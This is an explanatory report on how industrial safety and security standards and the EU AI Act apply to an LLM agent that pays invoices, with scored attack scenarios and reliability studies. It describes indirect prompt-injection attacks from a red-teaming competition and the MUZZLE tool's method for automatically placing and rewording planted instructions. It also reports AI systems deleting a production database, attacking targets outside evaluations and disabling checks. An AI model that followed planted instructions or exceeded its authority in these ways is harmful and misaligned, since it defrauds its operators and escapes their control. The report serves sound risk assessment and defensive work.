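A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Suppose an attack on a car's brake controller requires an expert (6), a month of work (4), confidential documents (7), moderate access to the car (4) and standard tools (0). The total is 21, so the attack's feasibility is low.

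The score can fall without any change to the car, because elapsed time and the expertise needed both depend on what experts know on the day of the rating. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* finds that new knowledge can change these two factors by up to 16 points. A drop of that size could move an attack that scores 25 from very low feasibility to high. Someone who publishes an exploit can therefore affect the rating more than the manufacturer's engineers can. This fits the standard's stated purpose of helping engineering keep up with "evolving attack methods" (ISO/SAE, 2021), but it means that each rating needs a date.

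The five factors of attack potential measure how hard a system is to attack, as the effort-based measures from the 1990s did, but not how many people will try. IEC 62443 mixes the two a little, because it includes motivation.

### Aircraft

Aviation has the strictest numerical limit. For large aeroplanes, a failure is catastrophic if it would probably destroy the aircraft, and the usual limit is about one such failure per billion flight hours. No single failure may have that effect, however unlikely the failure is.

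Testing alone cannot confirm such a rate, because by the rule of three it would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of the parts and calculate the rate of the whole. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the car will miss about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take roughly 100,000 successful stops. The sensors are a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so independence is a reasonable first assumption for accidents. It would be a poor assumption for an attack, because someone who had got into the computer that counts the sensors' votes could override all three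 at once.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives no rate for attacks. Its *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes one acceptable way to comply with the certification rules. The manufacturer looks for ways in which an "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction" could make the aircraft unsafe. After this work, the systems must have either no identifiable vulnerabilities or only ones that nobody can exploit to create an unacceptable effect.

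This requirement allows some grading, although it sounds absolute. Manufacturers weigh the severity of the effect against the difficulty of the attack, following a process in the industry document ED-202A. What counts as unacceptable depends on the type of aircraft. EASA gives the example of an attack with a "major" safety effect, which may be unacceptable for a large aeroplane but acceptable for a large helicopter. Where an aircraft needs protection, the manufacturer checks that protection by analysis, inspection and robustness tests, and when necessary by tests from a potential adversary's point of view. New threats after certification require a new assessment, so a manufacturer may have to reopen the security case even if it has met its target for random failures.

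The company could not claim that its purchasing agent has no identifiable vulnerabilities, because participants in the public competition on indirect prompt injection found successful attacks on all 13 models. It would have to rely on EASA's other option and show that even a hijacked agent cannot produce an unacceptable effect, for example because a separate program blocks payments to any account not in the supplier file. Much of the argument would then be about that program and how the company controls changes to the file.

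### Where do a language model's errors belong?

Some parts of an LLM agent fail in familiar ways. If a server crashes halfway through a transfer and the harness sends the payment twice, that is an ordinary malfunction. The model's own mistakes fit these standards less easily.

An agent's errors look random: it may read a smudged digit as a 6 on one run and as an 8 on the next. ISO 26262 recognises only systematic errors in software, but *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that machine-learning models are stochastic by nature and therefore also subject to random errors. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that an AI algorithm has a failure probability, and that engineers should allot it part of the system's budget for dangerous failures, much as they would for a valve.

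However, the model does not wear out. Replacing a worn valve solves the problem, but a new server running the same model will have the same difficulty with smudged digits. In this respect the errors are systematic. ISO 26262 defines a systematic error as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can eliminate. The requirement for such a change fits a language model quite well, since the company would have to change the model, its instructions or the quality of the scans, but the word "deterministic" does not fit if the model can read the same scan correctly on the next run.

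*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics apply to failures of conventional software, and rejects some engineers' argument that they do not because all software failures are systematic. A program that fails on one input will always fail on it, but the inputs may arrive at random, and so the failures do too. The probability of failure is *Q* = Σ *P*(*x*) θ(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the probability of receiving input *x* and θ(*x*) is the probability of failing on it. For conventional software, θ is either 0 or 1 for each input, so all the randomness comes from *P*(*x*). For a language model, θ can also be anything in between. A failure rate is meaningful for both, as long as *P*(*x*) describes the inputs the company will actually receive. However, copies of the same program or model share the same θ, so they do not fail independently as neighbouring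 valves do.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to the random label for a different reason. Methods for random hardware failures examine one component at a time, and measuring failure rates does not uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. A company that knows its agent misdirects 1 payment in 1,000 can estimate its losses, but it still does not know whether to buy a better scanner or forbid phrases like "the usual account". This is a good reason to look for design problems in addition to counting failures.

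Calling the errors systematic also has a practical drawback, because the prescribed remedies assume that developers can specify, inspect and correct the software. A trained model's specification is only implicit in its data, nobody can review the model like ordinary code, and its behaviour is hard to predict. According to Lundteigen, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI at all. The draft third edition divides software into three technology classes. It covers class I in full and class II with extra requirements from another document, but for class III it covers only the hardware that runs the software. A large language model probably belongs in class III, which is for software that existing methods cannot assure.

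Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, ran into the same difficulty with ISO 26262. The standard calls for developers to resolve every error they identify. If a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and measure the distance to within one metre, intensive testing will always find cases where it fails. Developers can make these failures rarer but cannot promise that no more will occur.

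ISO 21448 was written for this situation, and most of the purchasing agent's errors fit it. The agent misreads a blurred 8 although nothing has broken, just as the camera misses the dark coat. The manager's ambiguous order is a gap in the specification, which the standard also covers. Under the standard, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce them, set an acceptable rate for what remains, and keep monitoring after release. *Dual-Stage LLM Framework for Scenario-Centric Semantic Interpretation in Driving Assistance* (2026) also credits ISO 21448 in particular with acknowledging uncertainty and performance limits. It adds that the car standards leave open how engineers should expose and audit ambiguity of meaning. That work is a large part of assuring an agent that takes orders in plain English.

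Separating insufficiencies from malfunctions may not be worth the effort. Werling and colleagues complain that keeping two frameworks aligned creates extra work, and point out that engineers outside the car industry treat a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), which reports a small test of an LLM controlling a vehicle, does not separate the two either. Its safety argument counts refusals, long delays and sideways manoeuvres in response to a request about speed as failures relevant to hazards.

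Another difficulty is that a system can have a functional insufficiency only if it has a defined function. A lane-keeping system, for example, has one job on one kind of road. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, so they have too many possible uses for their risks to be tractable to evaluate. This is a strong objection to rating a model on its own under ISO 21448, but a weaker one to rating an agent that only pays invoices. Khlaaf's remedy is to define the operating conditions first, which the agent's owner can do.

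The third is that an attacker can exploit the same insufficiency. The agent obeys both a clerk's stray request and a fraudster's because it has difficulty telling instructions from data. Assigning this weakness to ISO 21448 does not determine which standard covers the loss. The company needs to know how often emails like the clerk's turn up in ordinary business, and how hard emails like the fraudster's are to write.

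On balance, ISO 21448 still describes a language model's errors better than the alternatives, because it allows for errors that remain after competent work and ties their rate to the conditions of use. It also suggests a way to divide an agent into parts. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system in which a simple limiter prevents violent steering. The limiter needs no camera, so engineers can build it to ISO 26262's highest level. Drivers can usually correct the milder errors that remain, and road tests can show whether those errors are rare enough, say one in 1,000 hours. In the purchasing agent, an ordinary program would act as the limiter by blocking large transfers, and an employee would take the driver's role by approving the rest. Werling and colleagues warn that the division stops working once there is no driver to rely on. An agent that makes payments without anyone checking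 them would have the same problem.

### Scoring a fraud against the purchasing agent

The five factors from ISO/SAE 21434 can also be used to rate a fraudulent email to the purchasing agent. The table gives plausible scores for three cases. In the first, a fraudster copies a published attack. In the second, an expert spends a month developing a new one. In the third, the agent reads only emails from known suppliers, so the fraudster has to break into a supplier's mailbox first.

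| Factor | Copied attack | Expert's new attack | Attack from a supplier's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 (high) | 13 (high) | 17 (medium) |

The equipment factor gives the company almost no information. A car thief might need a purpose-built device, but anyone attacking the agent by email needs only an email account and perhaps a chatbot to help with the wording. Equipment therefore scores zero in every column, and would score zero for nearly any text-based attack.

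Discovering an attack still takes expertise, at least against the more resistant models, but using one takes hardly any, since a layman could paste the competition's fake-control-panel template into an email. An attacker with a published exploit for a car may still have to open a door or solder a wire. When an attack is plain text, a description of it often includes everything an attacker needs, so publishing it can reduce both the required expertise and the elapsed time to zero.

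Knowledge of the item still matters somewhat. A fraudster who knows how a real supplier lays out its invoices has a better chance of getting a fake one past the people and programs that check them. Attackers may have less need to know the details of the agent's own set-up, as CAISI's tests suggested.

The scale's steps also cause problems. Suppose the company switches to a more resistant model, and the expert now needs two months instead of one. Elapsed time goes from 4 points to 17, the total rises from 13 to 26, and the feasibility rating drops from high to very low, skipping two grades. If the expert then posts the finished attack online, anyone can copy it, and the total falls to zero even though the agent has not changed.

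The scale also has no row for how often an attack works. CAISI's testers wrote attacks for one model that worked far more often than the best existing attack. The new attacks took skilled work, while a fraudster could have copied the existing one at once, so the scale would rate the weaker attack as the greater threat until somebody published the stronger ones. The extra attempts needed when an attack has a low success rate would not necessarily raise its score for elapsed time, because a computer can send 3,000 emails in well under a day, which still scores zero.

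IEC 62443's levels have a related weakness here. A bored teenager and an organised gang can both send a plain email, so the company cannot use "simple means" and "generic skills" to tell which it is facing. Resources and motivation still distinguish them, since a gang hoping for $40,000 can make more attempts.

The window of opportunity is the factor that applies best here, and the company has the most control over it. In the last column, most of the points come from having to break into a supplier's mailbox, and they would remain even if every known prompt injection were public. But they depend on how secure the suppliers' mailboxes are. An assessor who thought such break-ins fairly common might give the window 4 points instead of 10, which would lower the total to 11 and return the rating to high.

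## How are safety and security analyses joined, and do AI rules follow the same division?

A safety team and a security team can each follow their own standard correctly and still make conflicting design choices. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, gives the example of encryption, which protects a message against tampering but can delay it past the limit that a safety function allows. The later the teams discover such a conflict, the more work they have to repeat. Engineers have therefore developed ways to coordinate the two analyses, which they call co-engineering.

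### Two teams with agreed points of contact

IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), is a 30-page guide to using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. It remains current, but as a technical report it gives advice, not requirements. About five pages explain terms that the two families of standards define differently.

IEC TR 63069 keeps safety and security analyses separate. Its "safety domain" is the work that assigned people do under IEC 61508 and the results of that work, and its "security domain" is the equivalent for IEC 62443. Each group assesses its own risks. Both assessments then feed into a higher-level assessment, where the groups settle conflicts through a trade-off analysis.

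The security environment connects the safety and security analyses. IEC defines it as an area "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". The security team creates and maintains this area around the safety functions, so the safety team can analyse those functions on the assumption that nobody has tampered with them. Under this assumption, the failure rates of valves and other parts are meaningful again.

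The purchasing agent does not fit inside such an area, because it has to read emails from outside, any of which may contain a planted instruction. The company could instead draw the boundary around the payment program and the supplier file. The safety team could then assume that the file is intact, but not that the agent is doing what the company wants.

*Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) is a current specification that identifies the parts of IEC 62443 relevant to the safety controls of industrial machines. It focuses on intentional malicious actions but excludes physical tampering such as rewiring. It also excludes security problems that do not affect safety, so information flows mainly from the security team to the safety team. A company that took this approach would study how an attacker could misdirect a payment but not how one could obtain its suppliers' prices.

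One annex to IEC TS 63074 gives examples of the information that device suppliers, machine builders, integrators and users exchange. Another lists events that should trigger a new security assessment. An LLM agent has a similar supply chain, from the model's developer to the company that uses the agent, and a new model version would be an obvious trigger for reassessment.

IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), or IEC PAS 63325, set requirements for coordinating safety and security work from a control system's first concept to its decommissioning, with clauses on organisation, changes to the system and conflict resolution. IEC withdrew it in January 2025. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a provisional document that needs less consensus than a full standard, and IEC converts or withdraws it within four years. The withdrawal may therefore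 have little to do with the quality of the advice, but an assessor can no longer cite the document as a current requirement.

Safety and security teams can link specific results rather than only meet. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) proposes that the teams work independently but model how their results depend on each other. Its case study connects software-architecture requirements in IEC 61508 with security functions in the Common Criteria, a widely used security standard. It does this with a Bayesian belief network, a graph for calculating how evidence about one claim should change the probability of another. For the purchasing agent, the network might link the security claim that nobody has altered the supplier file to the safety claim that the payment program catches misread account numbers. If an audit weakened the first claim, the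 company would also have to lower its confidence in the second.

### One analysis for both

The alternative is a single analysis that looks for both accidental and malicious causes. Lisova and colleagues searched the literature from 2012 to 2017 and selected 33 papers on methods that consider both safety and security, 11 of them from 2017. Some methods run two analyses in parallel and reconcile the results, while others are unified from the start.

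Parallel methods may be the easiest to introduce, but the teams may need many rounds of revision to resolve conflicting requirements. Unified methods need fewer rounds, but they are more complex, can take longer than two separate analyses, and require companies to change more of their existing procedures. Lisova and colleagues question whether unified methods find hazards and vulnerabilities as well as specialised methods do. Their review does not settle this, since they class only one of the 33 validations as an empirical study and the rest as examples, case studies or conceptual sketches.

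Adding attacks to a safety analysis uncovers more hazards. *Inadequate Risk Analysis Might Jeopardize The Functional Safety of Modern Systems* (2018) describes a case study that added security threats to the analysis in IEC 62061, a machinery safety standard, and identified hazards that the traditional analysis would have missed. This is to be expected, because the traditional analysis did not cover attacks. A comparison with separate safety and security analyses, both done well, would be more informative.

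A unified analysis should work better when a loss requires both an accident and an attack. Suppose an employee mistakenly switches off the account check for an afternoon, and a fraudulent email arrives before anyone notices. The safety team might have judged an afternoon without the check to be harmless because the agent makes very few ordinary errors in that time. The security team might have assumed the check was always on. Steiner and Liggesmeyer's method, one of the 33, is designed to expose such cases. Analysts list the smallest combinations of events that would cause a loss, then handle each combination according to whether its events are accidental, malicious or a mix of both.

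Some unified methods also calculate a single risk figure, which is harder to defend. Suppose the company expects 10 misdirected payments a year from ordinary errors, based on tests, and between 0 and 50 from fraud, based on a guess. The total is between 10 and 60, and all of the uncertainty in it comes from the guess about fraud. Kriaa and colleagues, whose method is also in the review, found it hard to estimate the values for attacks, so they looked for decisions that would remain right over a wide range of values.

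### STPA-Sec

The best-known unified method is STPA-Sec, which Young and Leveson proposed in 2013. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method that treats accidents as failures of control. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, STPA assumes that most accidents in complex software systems start with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

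Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the purchasing agent, one loss is money the company cannot recover, and one hazard is a payment order with the wrong account number. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to each part of the system and what information comes back. The manager instructs the agent, the agent instructs the payment program, and the agent learns about the world from emails, invoices and bank confirmations.

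The next step is to find the unsafe control actions, meaning the orders that could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four ways in which an order can be unsafe:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| The controller gives an order that creates a hazard | The agent pays into an account that does not belong to the supplier |
| The controller fails to give a necessary order | The agent leaves a genuine invoice unpaid |
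| The order comes at the wrong time or in the wrong sequence | The agent pays before the goods arrive |
| The action stops too soon or continues too long | The agent keeps making a monthly payment after the contract has ended |

The analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action only in the last step, when STPA-Sec adds attacks to the accidental causes. A controller acts on what it believes about the situation. If the agent is wrong about the supplier's account, it sends the same order whether a smudged digit or a fraudster caused the mistake.

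The argument for working in this order is that analysts can list losses more completely than threats. Losses are few and fairly stable, while attackers keep inventing methods, and investigators may never learn what an attacker intended. A constraint that blocks the unsafe action also works against causes nobody thought of.

One such constraint is that the payment program must refuse any account not in the supplier file. This would stop the agent from paying the misread account, the temporary account in the clerk's email and probably the fraudster's account. It would not stop the payment that resulted from the manager's vague order, because the account of the subsidiary that the supplier had sold was still on file. That requires a second constraint, that somebody removes old accounts. STPA-Sec makes it easy to see how much one constraint covers, although an analysis that began by dividing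 the causes between two teams might also have found both constraints.

The method also works on software built around a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an LLM-based tool for hazard analysis, treating the model, the automatic checks on it and the engineer on call as controllers. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model, a report that went out with unresolved errors, and a system description tampered with to steer the analysis. The same procedure found all three, although only the tampering necessarily involves an attacker.

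Critics mostly object to what STPA-Sec overlooks. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises it for paying less attention to information-security problems that do not affect safety, such as breaches of confidentiality. Lisova and colleagues make a similar objection, and add that the method does not help analysts examine how security constraints weaken over time. This matters for LLM agents because a constraint can weaken as soon as someone publishes a working attack. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports several limitations after applying the method to a hybrid car's battery controls, and proposes improvements that helped identify attack scenarios better.

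In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) tested what other methods could add after they had used STPA and STPA-Sec on the Revolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. A diagram of how data moved through the vessel helped them find five more threats, mostly missing encryption between components. They found two more by describing how somebody might misuse the system, and one by drawing a tree of possible attack steps. They had listed loss of information as an unacceptable loss from the beginning, but that was not enough for them to find the ways it could happen. The control diagram had drawn their attention to steering and speed.

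Torkildson and colleagues also found additional needs for secure communication when they analysed security before safety, and they recommend a security analysis both before and after the safety analysis. The evidence comes from only one vessel, and a team may find more the second time it analyses a vessel because it knows the vessel better. Still, the result is a reason to have security specialists do their own search, even within a joint analysis.

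STPA-Sec also does not measure how often each cause produces a loss. The company may derive the same constraint from a misread digit and a fraudulent email, but it needs different evidence that the constraint holds in each case. For misreadings, it can run ordinary invoices through the payment program and count the errors that get past the file check. Running more ordinary invoices would not test what happens when a fraudster phones the employee who maintains the file and asks for a change of account. The company can therefore use one analysis to identify what could go wrong and still keep separate test results for errors and attacks.

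### A conflict and a synergy

Torkildson and colleagues cite a classification of four ways safety and security can interact. One can be a condition for the other, or the two can reinforce each other, conflict, or be independent. The purchasing agent provides examples of conflict and reinforcement.

A filter that blocks suspicious emails creates a conflict between security and paying suppliers on time. Suppose 2,000 supplier emails arrive each month, of which 5 are fraudulent. The filter stops 4 of the 5, but also 2% of the genuine emails, so about 40 of the 44 blocked emails are genuine. The security team would report that the filter had removed 80% of the fraudulent emails, while the people responsible for payments would be missing about 40 genuine ones. After a few weeks, employees might start releasing blocked emails without reading them, which would remove much of the protection.

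Under IEC TR 63069, the two groups would have to take this conflict to the higher-level assessment and decide what to give up. They might hold suspicious emails for an employee to check the same day, or let more fraudulent emails into the inbox because the payment program provides a second barrier. Either way, changing the filter affects both kinds of failure, so the company needs to repeat both kinds of test.

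A payment cap is a synergy because it protects against both errors and attacks. If the agent needs approval for any payment above $10,000, the wrong payment of $40,000 is held for review whether a misread digit or a fraud caused it. However, a fraudster who knows about the cap can request four payments of $9,900 instead, which a misread digit would not cause. The company would then need a second limit on the daily total to any one account, and perhaps a third across all new accounts, because the fraudster can open several. Tests on ordinary invoices would not reveal the need for these extra limits.

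### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides failures roughly as industrial standards do. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, output or performance. A misread invoice, a vague order and a clerk's stray request therefore belong under accuracy or robustness, while a planted instruction belongs under cybersecurity.

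The boundary differs slightly from the one between baseline unreliability and adversarially induced failure. An employee who tricks the agent for fun induces the failure, but may be an authorised user rather than a third party. The fifth paragraph also lists "model flaws" alongside attacks such as data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts a model's training data. A flaw can cause harm without an attacker, so an assessor would have to check whether somebody exploited it.

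These requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, says they start on December 2, 2027 for the law's listed high-risk uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include screening job applicants but not paying invoices, so Article 15 would probably not cover the purchasing agent. It would cover a recruitment agent, which would face much the same problem if an applicant hid instructions in a CV.

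Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the European Parliament, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 21, 2026.

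The standards under development keep this division. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the European Commission's request. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, work on a robustness standard began on August 4, 2026. DIN gives the same date for the accuracy standard. One working group is responsible for both, while another is writing the cybersecurity standard.

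The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft that went out for comment in May, has separate clauses on identifying threats, testing with adversarial inputs, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. Another clause covers threats to generative models, including large language models, and the draft requires documentation of the threats, risks and tests. A company that followed this structure would end up with a security file separate from its accuracy results.

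Article 15 sets separate duties but does not require an assessor to keep the evidence for them separate, so a provider could try to support two duties with one test that mixes attacks and ordinary errors. An assessor would then have good reason to ask for results broken down by cause, because a pooled failure rate does not show whether the system meets either duty. The draft cybersecurity standard would strengthen the assessor's case if its clauses on adversarial testing stay in the final version, but CEN and CENELEC can still change them.

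### Functional-safety documents and the US initiative

International documents on AI and functional safety are less definite about attacks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, discusses resilience to malicious inputs alongside other risk factors for AI in safety-related systems, such as transparency and the level of automation. It uses the same three technology classes as the draft third edition of IEC 61508. Like IEC TR 63069, it only offers guidance, so an assessor cannot use it to require separate evidence.

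ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors together, whereas ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat these causes separately. This partly addresses Werling and colleagues' complaint about maintaining two frameworks. Its list of causes does not include attacks, which carmakers handle under ISO/SAE 21434. An assessor who applies both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/SAE 21434 will probably receive two bodies of evidence, but only because the industry had already separated safety work from security work.

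In the United States, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage industry-led standards and open protocols for agents, and to support research on agent security and identity. At its launch, the initiative had no rule about how assessors should organise evidence. If later standards adopt NIST's broad sense of "security", which covers harm from uncompromised models, and do not require vendors to report results separately by cause, a vendor could combine ordinary errors and successful attacks in one security score.

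CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently more resistant to indirect prompt injection in the public competition. A company that chooses the most capable model to reduce ordinary errors therefore still has to measure the model's resistance to attack separately.

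## How often do agents fail without an attacker, and how often with one?

One large 2026 study measured how often 15 models failed at ordinary tasks, and another invited the public to attack 13 models and measured how often the attacks succeeded. The studies share no tasks and only two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most models, the published error rates and attack success rates therefore come from different teams using different tests.

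### Ordinary tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, and a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look unreliable.

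They ran every task five times to see whether the agent would get the same result. If it succeeds in a share *p*<sub>*t*</sub> of its runs on task *t*, its outcome consistency over *T* tasks is:

*C*<sub>out</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*<sub>*t*</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it. A task that the agent solves in three runs out of five scores only 0.04. With only five runs, the measure makes unstable agents look a little more stable than they are. If the agent's true chance of success is one half, the formula should give 0, but over five runs it gives 0.2 on average.

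A related measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* repeats of a task succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues, who introduced τ-bench in 2024. If the runs are independent:

pass^k = (1/*T*) Σ *p*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose two purchasing agents each process 90% of invoices correctly. Agent A always succeeds on the same 90% and always fails on the rest, so its pass^k for ten repeats is 90%. Agent B has a 90% chance of success on every invoice, so its pass^k is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Outcome consistency is 1 for agent A and 0.64 for agent B. Once the company knows which invoices agent A gets wrong, it can send them to an employee, but it can't do this for agent B, which could fail on any invoice. The company needs the agent to succeed on every repeat, but a fraudster needs only one of *k* attempts to work.

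Rabanser and colleagues also disrupted the agents' tools. They injected failed logins, faulty tool calls and other errors with a fixed probability of 20%, and compared the agent's accuracy with its accuracy under normal conditions:

*R*<sub>fault</sub> = min(Acc<sub>fault</sub> / Acc<sub>0</sub>, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 72% with faults scores 0.9. So does one that drops from 40% to 36%, because the ratio measures only the proportional loss.

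Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Most models handled technical faults well. They had more trouble when instructions were reworded without changing the meaning, and some handled this much better than others. On τ-bench, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for a company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers.

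The study used only two benchmarks and one harness for each. Where they could, the testers also set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random. Agents with more usual settings may be less consistent than these results suggest.

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) into one score, but they report safety separately. They define it as:

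*R*<sub>Saf</sub> = 1 − *P*(violation) × *E*[severity | violation]

A language model judges whether the agent broke a rule and how badly, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Safety is not included in the average because serious violations are rare, so an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

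Reporting safety separately only partly solves this problem, because the safety score is itself an average. The agent with the 1% catastrophe rate scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its tasks. A company would also need the number of severe violations.

The study covers natural variation and incidental faults, not attacks. Rabanser and colleagues say that a broader idea of robustness should include prompt injection, but their robustness score does not measure it. Random faults cannot stand in for attacks, because an attacker can choose when a fault happens. A fraudster who could make one of the agent's tools time out would do it when the payment program was about to check the supplier file.

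### Serious harm from harmless requests

Rabanser and colleagues recall that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in the same year, several AI systems that testers had asked only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation attacked real targets outside it.

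In response to one of these incidents, OpenAI tested whether a model will exceed its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), however, found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 in simulated cybersecurity evaluations, with the filters that normally block such actions switched off.

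The two results are compatible because the tests used different situations, and they show how much a rate of overreach depends on the situations that testers choose. Neither rate is an estimate for ordinary use, since both teams looked for situations in which a model might overstep. An employee can give the purchasing agent an impossible task without attacking it, but most of its tasks will be possible.

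Monitoring a model at work gives a figure closer to the operational profile. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes incidents involving disabled checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). The model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. At that rate, an agent that produces 100,000 completions a year would have fewer than 10 such incidents. This assumes that the monitor detects every incident and that the agent's work resembles the work Anthropic monitored.

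### The public competition

In a competition on indirect prompt injection with $40,000 in prizes, Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in roughly 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants wrote text for a fixed place in an email, file or web page that the agent would read while doing a harmless task. In one scenario, the agent was checking a user's inbox, and the planted text was an instruction to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its reply, so the rates exclude some attacks in which the agent did the harm without hiding it. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that call tools directly, 3.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen,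 and 2.5% against coding agents.

The failure rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in every scenario. A company that expects a single careless attempt might use the per-attempt rate, but the per-scenario rate is more relevant if it expects a determined fraudster who can keep trying.

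The rates also depend on who took part. An attempt counted even if the participant was only trying out an idea, so more beginners would probably have lowered every model's rate without making any model safer. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of real-world security. The ranking is more trustworthy, because the organisers hid the models' names and most models faced a similar number of people.

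Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real fraudster would usually know less, but could use only attacks that had already worked somewhere. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the same models, the success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% against Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

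### An automated attacker

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically finds injections against web-browsing agents. The program first gives the agent a harmless task, such as answering questions about a software project, and records what the agent reads. It then ranks the places where an outsider could add text, such as comments, and puts a placeholder in the most promising one to find out where planted text will appear in the model's input.

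MUZZLE then drafts an instruction and rewrites it until the model starts to depart from its task when given that input. Finally, it runs the complete agent. If the agent read the instruction but ignored it, MUZZLE changes the wording. If the agent never saw it, MUZZLE moves it to a different place on the website.

Syros and colleagues compared these attacks with fixed templates from WASP, an earlier benchmark for web agents. They ran each method ten times on each of three websites.

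| Website | Fixed templates | MUZZLE |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 10% | 90% |
| Discussion forum | 0% | 90% |
| Classified advertisements | 50% | 80% |
| All 30 runs | 20% | 86.7% |

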